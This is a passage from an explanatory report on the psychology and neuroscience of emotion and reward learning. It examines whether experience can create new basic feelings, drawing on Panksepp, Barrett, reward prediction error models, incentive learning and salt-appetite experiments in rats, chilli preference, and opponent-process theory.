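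A harder objection is that the children might smile and cry without feeling anything. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that they are awake, respond to their surroundings and express emotions, but asks whether they experience anything. Neurologists who have examined such children disagree. One team judged all four children it saw to be conscious, while another child's doctors found no definite awareness when the child was five. Brain scans cannot settle the question while scientists disagree about whether consciousness needs a cortex.

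### Panksepp's seven systems

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, thought that mammals inherit several distinct emotional feelings. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) lists seven systems deep in the brain, with names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. The four pleasant ones are SEEKING, which drives exploration and pursuit; LUST, which drives mating; CARE, which drives looking after young; and PLAY, which drives the rough-and-tumble of young animals. The three unpleasant ones are FEAR, RAGE and PANIC/GRIEF, the distress of separation from companions.

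Panksepp's main evidence comes from electrical stimulation. When experimenters pass a current through particular sites deep in an animal's brain, the animal behaves as if it were enraged or afraid, for example. If they let the animal control the current, it will work to turn the current on at some sites and off at others. There is no food to gain and no predator to escape, so Panksepp infers that the current itself feels good or bad. He adds that patients report comparable feelings when doctors stimulate comparable sites in their brains.

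Panksepp also used evidence from experiments in which animals had their cortex removed. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026), a defence of his theory, describes a class in which sixteen graduate students watched pairs of rats and had to say which rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve chose wrongly, usually because the rat without a cortex seemed more interested in the world. Such rats also play almost as vigorously as intact rats.

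Neither kind of experiment settles whether deep brain regions can produce feelings without the cortex. When a current stimulates a deep site in an intact brain, signals also travel up to the cortex, and the feeling might arise there. Panksepp thought this possible but needlessly complicated. Experiments on animals without a cortex rule this out, but the animals cannot report what they feel. White mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who laughed or cried when doctors stimulated a deep region of their brains. Those who laughed reported real mirth, but those who cried did not feel sad. Deep stimulation can therefore produce an emotional display with no matching feeling, so we should be careful about inferring feelings from the tears of a newborn or of a child without a cortex.

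Even if all seven systems produce feelings, they may not produce seven kinds of valence. An animal that keeps turning on a current shows that it likes the current, and perhaps how much, but not that the pleasantness of play differs in kind from the pleasantness of exploring.

Panksepp gave learning a large role, but only above the inherited level. He distinguished three levels of emotion:

- **Primary:** unlearned feelings and urges, such as a rat's terror when a current reaches its FEAR system.
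- **Secondary:** conditioned emotions, such as its fear of a tone that has often come before a shock.
- **Tertiary:** reflective emotions, which involve thought, such as a person's worry about next year's rent.

On this theory, experience attaches existing feelings to new objects and mixes them with thoughts, but it does not add an eighth system, so the set of basic feelings is fixed.

Newborns may not have all seven feelings, because some may mature later. White writes that human infants are born with a full set of feelings, but Panksepp's list includes LUST, which does not fully work until sexual maturity, and CARE, which in many mammals depends on the hormones of pregnancy and birth. FEAR may also mature after birth. Goksan and colleagues cite experiments in which rat pups did not learn to avoid danger until they were ten days old, when their amygdalas became more active.

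### Emotions as learned concepts

In her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that a baby has "core affect" but does not yet have anger, fear or sadness. Core affect is the term she and James Russell use for how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels and how activated they are. Barrett thinks babies acquire anger, fear and sadness by learning concepts.

On Barrett's account, the brain constantly uses past experience to predict what the body will need and what its sensations mean. Suppose a boy feels tense and unhappy when another child takes his truck, and his father says, "You're angry." He hears the same word when his tower falls down and when it is time to leave the park. His bodily state and behaviour may differ each time, but the word leads him to group these occasions under one concept. Later, when he feels unpleasant tension again, his brain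 uses the concept to make sense of it and prepare a response, and he then feels angry. She does not think he felt anger before he learned the concept.

In 2007, Linda Camras and colleagues reported that eleven-month-old American, Chinese and Japanese babies showed no distinct facial expressions for anger and fear in situations designed to frustrate or frighten them mildly. This fits Barrett's theory, which predicts that babies won't show a separate face for each emotion, better than the idea that each basic emotion comes with its own face. But the babies' other behaviour did differ between the situations, so they were not all in the same state of general distress. Panksepp's theory would predict such a difference, since FEAR and RAGE produce different urges.

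Barrett can accept that animals inherit separate circuits for fleeing, freezing and attacking, but she denies that activity in such a circuit is itself the emotion of fear or anger. Part of the dispute is therefore about which states to call fear or anger, and the rest is about experience. If activity in a baby's escape circuit feels different to her from being held down, even before she has any concept of fear or anger, then Panksepp is right about a difference in feeling that Barrett leaves out.

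Barrett gives learning a larger part than Panksepp does, but her theory gives little support to the idea that experience creates new basic feelings. A person who learns the concept of nostalgia can feel something new, but the new parts are the interpretation, the memories and the bodily predictions. The valence of nostalgia still falls somewhere between unpleasant and pleasant, so it counts here as a new mixture rather than a new basic feeling.

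### Is the pleasure of company learned?

In 2018, Shir Atzil, Barrett and colleagues extended this approach to social life in *Growing a Social Brain*, proposing that babies are not born social. A newborn cannot feed herself, keep warm or calm down without help. Whenever someone feeds, warms or calms her, she also sees a face, hears a voice and smells skin. She learns to associate these with relief, and so company becomes rewarding.

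Djerassi, Ophir and Atzil (2021), in *What Is Social about Autism?*, state part of the idea as a formula:

η ∝ ∂log(A) / ∂log(C)

C is a concept, such as the concept of the mother, and η is how fast the baby learns it. A is the regulation of the baby's body, including temperature, energy and arousal. The right-hand side is the proportional change in A for a small proportional change in C. A baby should therefore learn fastest about whatever most affects her bodily state, which in the first months is nearly always a person. The formula makes the hypothesis precise, but it does not come from measurements of babies.

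In support, Djerassi and colleagues point out that the brain regions active in social situations also handle bodily regulation, movement and other things that matter to a person. This shows that social value has no brain region of its own. But people don't have to learn to enjoy sweetness, and that pleasure also depends on shared reward circuits.

*The ontogeny of face recognition* reports an experiment that bears more directly on the proposal. A researcher gave babies aged nine and twelve weeks a sweet taste, eye contact or both. Calm babies came to prefer looking at the researcher over a stranger only when they had received both. The finding supports Atzil's view that a bodily pleasure can help a baby to value a person. However, the sweet taste worked only with eye contact, so the babies were already treating eye contact as special. They might have learned to do so in their first weeks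 or inherited the tendency.

The opposing view is that the need for company is inherited. In Panksepp's theory, a young mammal's cries for its mother come from PANIC/GRIEF, a system that evolved because infants without a carer died. Carruthers suggests that people may also inherit motives to favour their own group. *Toward reframing brain-social dynamics* (Faraji and Metz, 2023) allows for both inheritance and learning. It suggests that instinctive drives to live in groups may have helped brains evolve to learn from social experience.

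Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s ruled out the simplest learning account, that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them. He gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire mother gave milk, the monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Atzil's proposal could still be right, because it includes warmth and soothing as well as food, and soft cloth may calm a monkey.

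But Atzil's proposal then needs an explanation of why contact is soothing. If a stranger's voice or touch calms a newborn who has never had food or warmth from anyone, company is already a primary reward. The proposal differs from the inherited-need view only if the soothing can be traced to something that is not social.

If Atzil is right, people learn to enjoy company, and it would be one of the most important things they learn to enjoy. But company could still bring the same pleasure that warmth, food and calm already did, rather than a new one.

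### Do finer distinctions mean new feelings?

If people build emotions out of concepts, their emotions should become more finely divided as they grow up. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's emotions apart "emotion differentiation". They usually measure it by asking people to rate several emotions on many occasions and checking how independently the ratings vary. Someone whose ratings of anger, sadness and fear always rise and fall together seems to be reporting little more than "bad".

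In *The Nonlinear Development of Emotion Differentiation* (2018), Erik Nook and colleagues showed unpleasant pictures to 143 people aged five to 25, who rated how angry, disgusted, sad, scared and upset each picture made them. Differentiation, the degree to which the ratings distinguished these feelings from one another, fell from childhood to adolescence and rose again in early adulthood.

Nook and colleagues found that five-year-olds scored higher than teenagers at telling emotions apart partly because the young children tended to report one emotion at a time. A child who calls one picture only scary and another only sad gets a high score, even if both pictures made her feel much the same. Teenagers more often reported several emotions at once, perhaps before learning to tell apart emotions that occur together. The scores therefore partly reflect how people of different ages use emotion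 words, and probably do not show that five-year-olds have finer feelings than teenagers.

Nook and colleagues (2017) studied how people aged six to 25 judge which emotions are alike. Children relied mainly on whether an emotion was good or bad, while older participants also considered how activated it was. Growth in verbal knowledge helped explain this change more than general reasoning ability did, which fits Barrett's account of how concepts develop. But a six-year-old who groups calm with excitement because both are good may still clearly feel the difference between them.

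Finer emotion concepts could improve a person's reports without changing her feelings, help her notice differences she had been missing, or change the feelings themselves. A teenager who decides she is hurt, not angry, may stop planning revenge and start wanting an apology. Her thoughts and urges have then changed along with the label, and the emotion as a whole may be new to her. Researchers would need evidence other than ratings of emotion words to show that its unpleasantness is also new in kind.

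### Findings that would favour each theory

The strongest evidence for Panksepp's theory would come from people who can describe their feelings while doctors stimulate deep sites in their brains. Suppose stimulating two sites felt equally pleasant, but patients could reliably tell the two pleasures apart without knowing which site was active. If they could still tell them apart when their sensations, thoughts and urges were the same, this would support the idea that people inherit several kinds of pleasantness. If they no longer could, the systems would more likely share one kind.

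Barrett's theory predicts that the same bodily state can become different emotions in people with different concepts. Researchers could test this by teaching some children a new emotion concept, giving other children equally interesting lessons about something else, and then putting both groups in the same situation. If the first group's behavior and bodily responses changed, as well as the words they chose, that would suggest the concept had changed the emotion. The theory would be hard to defend if babies showed separate patterns of feeling for fear and anger long before they could have learned those concepts.

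The best test of Atzil's proposal would be to raise young animals with a machine that gives them food and warmth, and with regular company from animals that provide neither. If the proposal is right, the young animals should become attached to the machine and care little for the company. If they sought the company anyway, and cried when it left, the need for company would probably be inherited.

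## How does learning attach value to things that had none?

If babies learn to enjoy company because it comes with food and warmth, they learn it through a process that psychologists have studied in animals for over a century. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at signals that had meant nothing to them until they regularly preceded food. People may come to care about banknotes, exam marks and the sound of a friend's car in much the same way. Whether such learning could give anyone a new kind of feeling depends on whether it creates new value or only transfers the value of something like food to the signal for it.

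### Learning from surprise

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that animals don't link two events simply because they happen close together, as psychologists had once assumed. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount his experiment in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Kamin trained rats until they fully expected an outcome after a signal, then presented a new signal together with the old one. The rats learned little about the new signal, even though the outcome followed it every time, because the outcome no longer surprised them. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

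In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into a formula. For a single signal it is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

The part in brackets is the surprise, or "reward prediction error". It is positive when the reward is better than the animal expected, negative when it is worse, and zero when it is as expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the animal learns from each surprise. Researchers still use this rule; for example, *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) applies it to monkeys, starting from a value of zero.

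Suppose a tone sounds just before a rat gets a drop of sugar water. The sugar is worth 16 to the rat, in arbitrary units, and the tone is worth nothing at first. The learning rate is 0.5, which is high but keeps the example short. After four trials, the sugar stops.

| Trial | Tone's value before | Reward | Surprise | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | +16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | +8 | 12 |
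| 3 | 12 | 16 | +4 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | +2 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | −15 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 0 | −3.75 | 1.875 |

The tone gains less value on each rewarded trial because the sugar surprises the rat less. When the sugar stops, the surprise turns negative and the tone loses its value, which psychologists call extinction. The formula also explains blocking. If two signals occur together, the rat expects the sum of their values. Once the tone's value reaches 16, a light that comes on with it gains no value, because the surprise is 16 − (16 + 0) = 0.

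Extinction does not always erase what an animal has learned. Nutrition Insight's *Satiety can prompt a desire to eat more, researchers find* describes an experiment by Scott Schepers and Mark Bouton with 32 rats. For twelve days the rats were full, and pressing a lever earned them treats. For the next four days they were hungry, and pressing earned nothing. When they were full again, they went back to pressing. The simple formula cannot explain this, because it has only one value for the lever, and the four unrewarded days should have lowered it. A learned value can therefore stop affecting behavior and later return, and a person might mistake the returning pleasure for a new one.

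### Where the value comes from

Applying the formula repeatedly shows what a signal's value consists of. If the value starts at zero, the learning rate is α, and R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards on trials 1 to n, then the value after trial n is:

Vₙ = α[Rₙ + (1 − α)Rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²Rₙ₋₂ + …]

After the fourth trial in the example, this gives 0.5 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 15. Every term comes from a reward the rat received, with older rewards counting for less. A signal's value can never exceed the largest reward that followed it, and it stays at zero if no reward ever follows.

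In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to chains of events. In their version, the surprise also includes the value of what the animal now expects next, discounted for delay. If a light regularly comes before the tone, the light gains value from the tone, even if sugar never directly follows the light. The chain can be long, as when someone values a qualification because it leads to a job, and the job because it pays for food. On this model, learning spreads value from existing rewards but creates no new source of it, because without a reward somewhere in the chain, every surprise would be zero and nothing would gain value.

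This fits the fixed-stock thesis but doesn't prove it, because the model takes the rewards as given. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes the usual assumption that evolution has made some outcomes good and others bad for each species. A modeller who enters 16 for sugar has assumed that sugar is good. If experience could create a new primary source of pleasure, the formula would not reveal it. The tone's value is also only a prediction of reward, not a feeling.

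The formula became central to neuroscience in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared it with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward did not arrive, and at their usual rate when a reward came as expected. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the added signal, as though the reward had surprised them. Rats without dopamine still show "liking" reactions to sugar, so the dopamine signal is better evidence about learning and wanting than about pleasure.

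The formula also measures all rewards on one scale, and some experiments support this. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes one in which a signal for water blocked learning about a new signal for food, as if the rats had simply expected something good. A signal that no food was coming also blocked learning about a signal for a shock, so missing a meal and getting a shock seem to share some kind of badness. But Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if both are equally good. The brain must therefore track which reward is coming as well as how good it is, though this doesn't show that the rewards feel good in different ways.

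*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that animals learn a fixed share from each trial. In the experiment, thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation at the tone, while those that waited ten minutes needed about nine. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, even though one had ten times as many pairings. Mice that learned to fear a signal for a shock showed the same pattern. Burke and colleagues suggest that each reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. This changes the account of how fast a signal gains value, but the learning still starts with a reward.

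Animals can also learn without any reward. A rat can learn that a light comes before a tone when neither has any value to it. If the tone later becomes valuable, the rat may respond to the light too. So an animal can store a fact before the fact matters to it, which is important for understanding the salt experiment.

### Incentive learning

In the worked example, sugar was worth the same on every trial, but the pleasure of real rewards changes with the state of the body. Berridge describes how food becomes more pleasant when we are hungry, warmth when we are cold, and coolness when we are hot. The physiologist Michel Cabanac called this change "alliesthesia". In most of these cases, a familiar pleasure becomes stronger or weaker.

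Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists who worked together at Cambridge, found that rats often do not allow for a change in hunger when they decide what to work for. In an experiment that Balleine published in 1992, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. He then let some of them eat freely before testing them all with a lever that no longer delivered anything, so that they could not learn about the pellets during the test. The rats that had eaten freely pressed less than the hungry rats only if they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Otherwise, they pressed just as often.

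Rats that learned to press a lever for a new food when full did not press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson call this process incentive learning, in which an animal finds out how good a reward is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same with thirst. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink, and some then drank water freely before the test. Among those that drank, rats that had previously tried the flavoured drink when they were not thirsty pressed only 40 per cent as often as in their last training session, while rats without that experience pressed 107 per cent as often. Each group had only eight rats, but other studies have found the effect repeatedly.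 *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated Balleine's result with hunger, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* demonstrated incentive learning in mice.

This is a strict case of value that is available only through experience. The rats had tasted the drink, were in the relevant bodily state, and knew which action produced which drink. In a further experiment by Lopez and colleagues, rats earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that earned the drink they had previously tried in that state. Rats that had not tried the drink when they weren't thirsty lacked only the knowledge of how good it would be in that state, which they could get only by drinking it.

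But experience did not create the value that the rats discovered. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that were not thirsty and then tested them when they were. Thirst did not make the rats press the lever more if they had never had the drink while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, these rats pressed at much the same rate as thirsty rats that had already had it in that state. The drink was rewarding as soon as they tasted it, so they had to learn its worth only to plan for it, not to enjoy it.

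### Do young rats have to learn hunger and thirst?

Adult rats must learn how good a particular food or drink is in a new state. Young rats may even have to learn to look for food or water at all.

W. G. Hall and colleagues studied how newly weaned rats come to look for water when dehydrated. A rat's body responds to dehydration very soon after birth, and dehydrated newborns readily swallow water put in their mouths. Yet according to *The Acquisition of an Appetite* (2000), weanling rats do not look for water when they are dehydrated. Preventing early experience of dehydration delayed this behaviour, which suggests that maturation alone does not explain it. A single pairing of water with dehydration was enough to get the rats to look for water. Myers and Hall (2001), in *Experience with Drinking While Dehydrated is Required for Weanling Rats*, identify the necessary experience as drinking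 while dehydrated.

Burton and Balleine describe similar evidence for hunger. In 1964, Robert Moll found that young rats deprived of food for the first time ate less than they needed, and ate more as they gained experience. In 2002, Mark Changizi, Hall and a colleague found that rat pups deprived of food looked for it only if they had previously eaten while deprived.

These pups may already feel hunger and thirst without knowing what would relieve them, or they may feel only a vague discomfort that does not yet include a desire for food or water. Their behaviour fits either possibility. Steven Byrnes, in the essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, describes something similar in his own children, who get grumpy rather than hungry when they miss a meal and are shocked at the first bite by how much they wanted food.

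The desire for water may first appear after a drink because experience connects an inherited need to the thing that satisfies it. Under the formula, a young rat can learn from its first drink only if that drink is already rewarding, so the relief must come before the learning. This explanation is simpler than supposing that experience created a new feeling. In the terms used here, the rat's wanting has acquired a new object. The rat needs only one drink to learn this, which also suggests that the machinery was nearly complete beforehand.

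### A value that the rats never learned

The simple formula cannot explain Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment. Their rats learned that a lever signalled disgusting brine, and were then made salt-deficient. The rats craved the lever the first time they saw it in that state. According to the formula, the lever should have kept its negative value until the rats had tasted brine as pleasant.

The twelve rats had also learned that another lever signalled sugar and a third signalled nothing. Salt shortage did not change how they behaved towards either of these, so it had not simply made them more excitable. Most rats also showed "liking" reactions to the salt lever before any brine arrived. The lever's value rose and fell with the state of their bodies. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, it had lost much of its attraction, even though the last strong brine they had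 tasted had been pleasant.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) proposes a way to calculate such changes. Leaving out the value of later events, the version for cases where a signal turns from bad to good is:

present wanting = learned value + log κ

The number κ (kappa) represents the present state of the brain's reward systems. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the signal, so log κ is zero and the learned value does not change. If the lever's learned value is −15 and salt shortage raises log κ to 20, its present value becomes +5. The formula describes the reversal but does not explain why it affected only one lever. For the reversal to be that specific, the rats also needed to remember that this lever led to a salty taste.

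A bodily state can therefore reveal a value that an animal never learned. The lever makes the rat expect salt, and when its body is short of salt, inherited mechanisms respond to that expectation.

Other models build the same idea into the reward itself. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) makes the reward depend on how far the body is from its proper balance. The same mouthful of brine can then have a positive value for a salt-deficient rat and a negative value for a healthy one, and the rat's history doesn't have to determine either value.

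Recent experiments support this link between need and reward. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) ran salt solutions into rats' mouths. Only salt-deficient rats showed appetitive behaviour, and dopamine release followed a similar pattern. Once a rat had received enough salt to replace what it had lost, both responses dropped sharply, and the dopamine response fell just before the behaviour changed. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) reports that mice's dopamine responses to signals for food and water also depend on the matching need. However, those mice had trained while short of both food and water, so they could have learned when each was valuable.

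Dopamine may not be necessary for every part of salt appetite. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the body's need for it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite.

The rats in the 2013 experiment may also have learned beforehand that salt was good. Byrnes points out that they may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food. They could then have learned a general rule that salt is good when they need it. He thinks this is less likely than an inherited response, but it would be worth testing with animals whose salt intake had been controlled from birth. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the evidence that salt shortage causes such changes is more limited in people.

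### Why do some values need tasting?

Balleine's rats had to taste the food in a new bodily state before they changed how hard they worked for it, but the salt-deficient rats changed their response to the lever at once. One difference is that the salt lever was a signal, whereas Balleine's rats had to press their lever. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, argue that bodily states directly change how appealing signals are, but that animals have to learn how these states change the value of an action's result.

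Byrnes thinks the time between the expectation and the reward matters more. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, and the brine arrived the moment it withdrew. In the food experiments, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. When Balleine changed how hungry his rats were, they immediately changed how often they opened the flap, but not how often they pressed the lever. A full rat would press eagerly and then leave the flap shut. When he and his colleagues later removed the flap, so that the lever was the last step before the food, lever pressing also responded directly to hunger.

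Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found a similar pattern when they changed the value of a reward by making rats ill. Rats had to perform two actions to get sugar water, and immediately afterwards some were given an injection that made them sick. The next day, these rats cut back on the second action but not the first. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action only after tasting the sugar again. This may also explain Robert Rescorla's finding that rats could adjust without tasting the reward again, since his apparatus had no flap.

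Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already developed an aversion to watermelon, but it did not affect his decision to look for some.

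A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and David Nicholas suggests that the difference is not simply between salt and food. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water without working for it, and others had the reverse arrangement. When the experimenters later made the rats salt-deficient, both groups pressed equally often, and more than they would have without the shortage. The shortage apparently increased pressing because the rats associated the cage with salt, not because they knew that the lever produced it. An inherited value can therefore motivate an animal without guiding it to the action that gets what it needs.

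### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changes | What is already there | Sense of "new feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tone comes before sugar | The tone becomes attractive | The value of sugar | New object |
| A rat eats a familiar food in a new state of hunger | The rat learns how good the food is in that state | The effect of hunger on pleasure | New strength |
| A young rat drinks while dehydrated for the first time | It starts to look for water when dehydrated | The reward of drinking | New object |
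| A salt-deficient rat sees the brine lever | The lever becomes attractive without further learning | The inherited response to salt shortage | New object, or a late-maturing state if salt hunger has its own pleasure |

All of these cases can be explained without a new kind of pleasure. But the experiments were not designed to find one. They measured what rats sought or how their faces moved, not how their pleasures felt. They also do not rule out new mixtures of feelings in people, whose feelings can include beliefs about what a reward means.

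To show that experience can create new basic feelings, we would need a case in which it creates a source of value that does not depend on earlier rewards or on an inherited response to the body's needs. A learned reward that persisted long after its original source had gone would be a better candidate than a tone that signals sugar, because the tone loses its value when the sugar stops.

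## Can a learned pleasure come to stand on its own?

A learned reward would count as a new basic good feeling if it met two conditions. It would have to stay rewarding after the thing that first made it rewarding was gone, whereas a tone that signals sugar loses its appeal once sugar stops following it. It would also have to be able to make other things rewarding, as sugar can.

The second test is easier. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, describes animals that have learned to associate a token with food. They will then learn to do whatever earns them tokens, even if those actions never lead to food. But the token should lose its value, as the tone does, once it stops predicting food.

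A reward that passed both tests would be a new source of value, though the pleasure it gave might not be a new kind.

### Acquired tastes

Chilli burns the mouth, and people usually dislike it when they first taste it. Paul Rozin lived for a month in a village near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, to find out how people come to like it. As he recalls in WGBH's *how do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), the children there began to like chilli at about four or five.

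In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) drew on interviews, observations and measurements in Mexico and the United States, and concluded that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chilli seems to be enough to make people like it. People who like chilli still feel the burn and enjoy it, rather than having lost feeling in their mouths. Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* adds that if years of eating chilli dulled the mouth, older people should tolerate more of it, but Rozin and Schiller found no link between tolerance and age. In the late 1970s, the snack company Frito-Lay tried to sell Mexicans chilli-flavoured corn chips without capsaicin, the chemical that burns. The chips failed. Snacks fail for many reasons, but we would expect this if people wanted the burn.

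Among the explanations Rozin and Schiller consider is that the burn of chilli may become pleasant because it comes with other good things. Chilli improves bland food, it may have welcome effects after a meal, and a child who eats it may win her family's approval. This would be ordinary reward learning, in which the burn comes to produce pleasures that people could already feel. However, experimenters failed to give rats a taste for capsaicin through standard reward training.

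Another possibility is that people enjoy the burn because they first disliked it. Chilli sets off an inherited warning system without doing harm, and the eater enjoys knowing that the alarm is false. Rozin and Schiller compare this to riding a roller coaster or taking a very hot bath. This idea would explain why many people prefer a burn just short of unbearable, and perhaps why rats, which may be unable to think "this is harmless", don't acquire the taste. The pleasure would then be a new mixture of an alarming sensation and a reassuring belief. The pleasure should disappear if the eater came to believe that the sauce was injuring her.

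Neither explanation requires a new kind of pleasantness. Chilli eaters also still eat chilli with food and often in company, so it is hard to tell whether the liking has become independent of its origins. To find out, researchers would have to remove the good food, the company and the approval for a long time and see whether people still sought the burn.

### Feelings that produce their opposites

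In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) gave a different account of how people come to seek what once hurt or frightened them. They proposed that the brain automatically opposes many strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, and that this opposition grows stronger with use.

Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, uses the example of a cat that meets a dog. The dog triggers fear, which he calls the *a* process. The fear triggers an opposing *b* process, which is slow to build up and slow to fade. What the cat feels at any moment depends on the difference between the two:

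strength of feeling = |a − b|

While *a* is larger than *b*, the cat is afraid. When the dog leaves, *a* quickly falls to zero but *b* lingers, so the cat feels relief. Repeated encounters don't change *a*, but they make *b* start sooner, grow larger and last longer.

Suppose a parachutist's free fall produces an *a* of 10, in arbitrary units. On his first jumps, *b* reaches only 2, so he feels 8 units of terror in the air and 2 of elation on the ground. After many jumps, *b* reaches 9. He now feels 1 unit of terror and 9 of elation.

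Solomon found this pattern in a study of military parachutists. On their first jumps, they looked terrified in free fall. After landing, they were stunned for a few minutes, then smiled and chattered for about ten minutes. Experienced jumpers showed little fear, and their exhilaration often lasted two or three hours. With opiates, the feelings come in the reverse order. The first doses bring intense pleasure followed by mild discomfort. After many doses, the pleasure has faded, the withdrawal is agonising, and the user takes the drug largely to end it.

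Solomon thought that this growth did not depend on associating one thing with another. His best evidence comes from ducklings, which follow a moving object as they would their mother and cry when it disappears. Starr, who worked in his laboratory, gave four groups of ducklings a total of six minutes each with such an object. Three groups had it for twelve periods of 30 seconds, with gaps of one, two or five minutes, and the fourth had it without a break. With one-minute gaps, the crying increased until the ducklings cried for about three quarters of the minute after each separation. It increased less with two-minute gaps and not at all with five-minute gaps, perhaps because *b* had time to fade before the object returned.

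The ducklings with one-minute gaps might have learned that the object's arrival meant it would soon leave, or that crying brought it back. But the fourth group cried just as much the first time the object disappeared, before they could have learned either.

Solomon's evidence suggests that the after-feeling is inherited. Ducklings cry after their first separation from their mother. In a brief, incomplete experiment, Solomon gave a bottle to sleeping babies about twelve hours old, who were probably not hungry, and took it away after a minute. They cried within ten seconds. Solomon nevertheless describes the parachutist's exhilaration as a new source of reward that could never have arisen without repeated jumps. He also suggests that a duckling might have no other way of feeling the particular distress that follows its mother's disappearance. But since the after-feeling is there from the start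 and repetition can make it much stronger, this report classes the change as new strength.

Solomon suspected that when the first feeling is unpleasant, the *b* process might consist of the brain's own opioids. If so, the parachutist's exhilaration comes from a system that everyone has. A drug that blocks opioids should then abolish the exhilaration and make the jump terrifying again. By 1980, experiments with such a drug had given mixed results for pain, and Solomon had only proposed trying it on sauna bathers and parachutists.

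The after-feeling also fails the first test, because it never occurs without the original event and it weakens with disuse, so a parachutist who stops jumping loses his exhilaration.

The theory also leaves out pleasure felt during the event. Experienced parachutists report a thrill during the fall, and chilli eaters enjoy the burn while it lasts. Subtracting *b* from *a* weakens an unpleasant feeling, but the feeling becomes pleasant only if *b* exceeds *a* during the event, which is not the pattern Solomon describes as standard. A simpler explanation for the thrill is that parachutists know the danger is under control. Solomon himself was uneasy that no experiment had yet refuted the theory, and wondered whether it explained too much.

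### Allport's independent motives

If Solomon is right, a motive can start with one reward and continue because of another. A recruit first jumps because he is ordered to, and later for the exhilaration. In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport went further, arguing that adult motives can become independent of whatever first produced them. He called this "functional autonomy".

Allport gave everyday examples of something that began as a means becoming an end. A man goes to sea to earn a living, grows rich on land, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman takes great care over his work even though his income no longer depends on it. A mother at first looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours would say, but comes to do it with joy.

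The usual objection is that hidden rewards keep such motives going. The former sailor may miss the company and the freedom. The craftsman may enjoy his customers' admiration, or feel ashamed of shoddy work. An observer could easily miss such a reward in Solomon's parachutists. Someone who knew only about the orders and the pay might conclude that a veteran who jumps at weekends has an independent motive, when he gets hours of exhilaration from every jump.

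Allport's defenders can fairly reply that no example would satisfy a critic who can always imagine another hidden reward. But Allport's examples don't explain how a motive becomes independent, or why one craftsman keeps taking care in his work after he stops being paid while another does not. Studying a learner whose rewards we know would help.

### A standard learned from a tutor

A young male zebra finch memorises the courtship song of an adult male, his tutor, and then practises for weeks until he can reproduce it. He gets no food for singing it correctly. He must have some way of telling good attempts from bad ones, and he cannot have inherited the details of the song he is aiming for, because each bird copies his own tutor's song.

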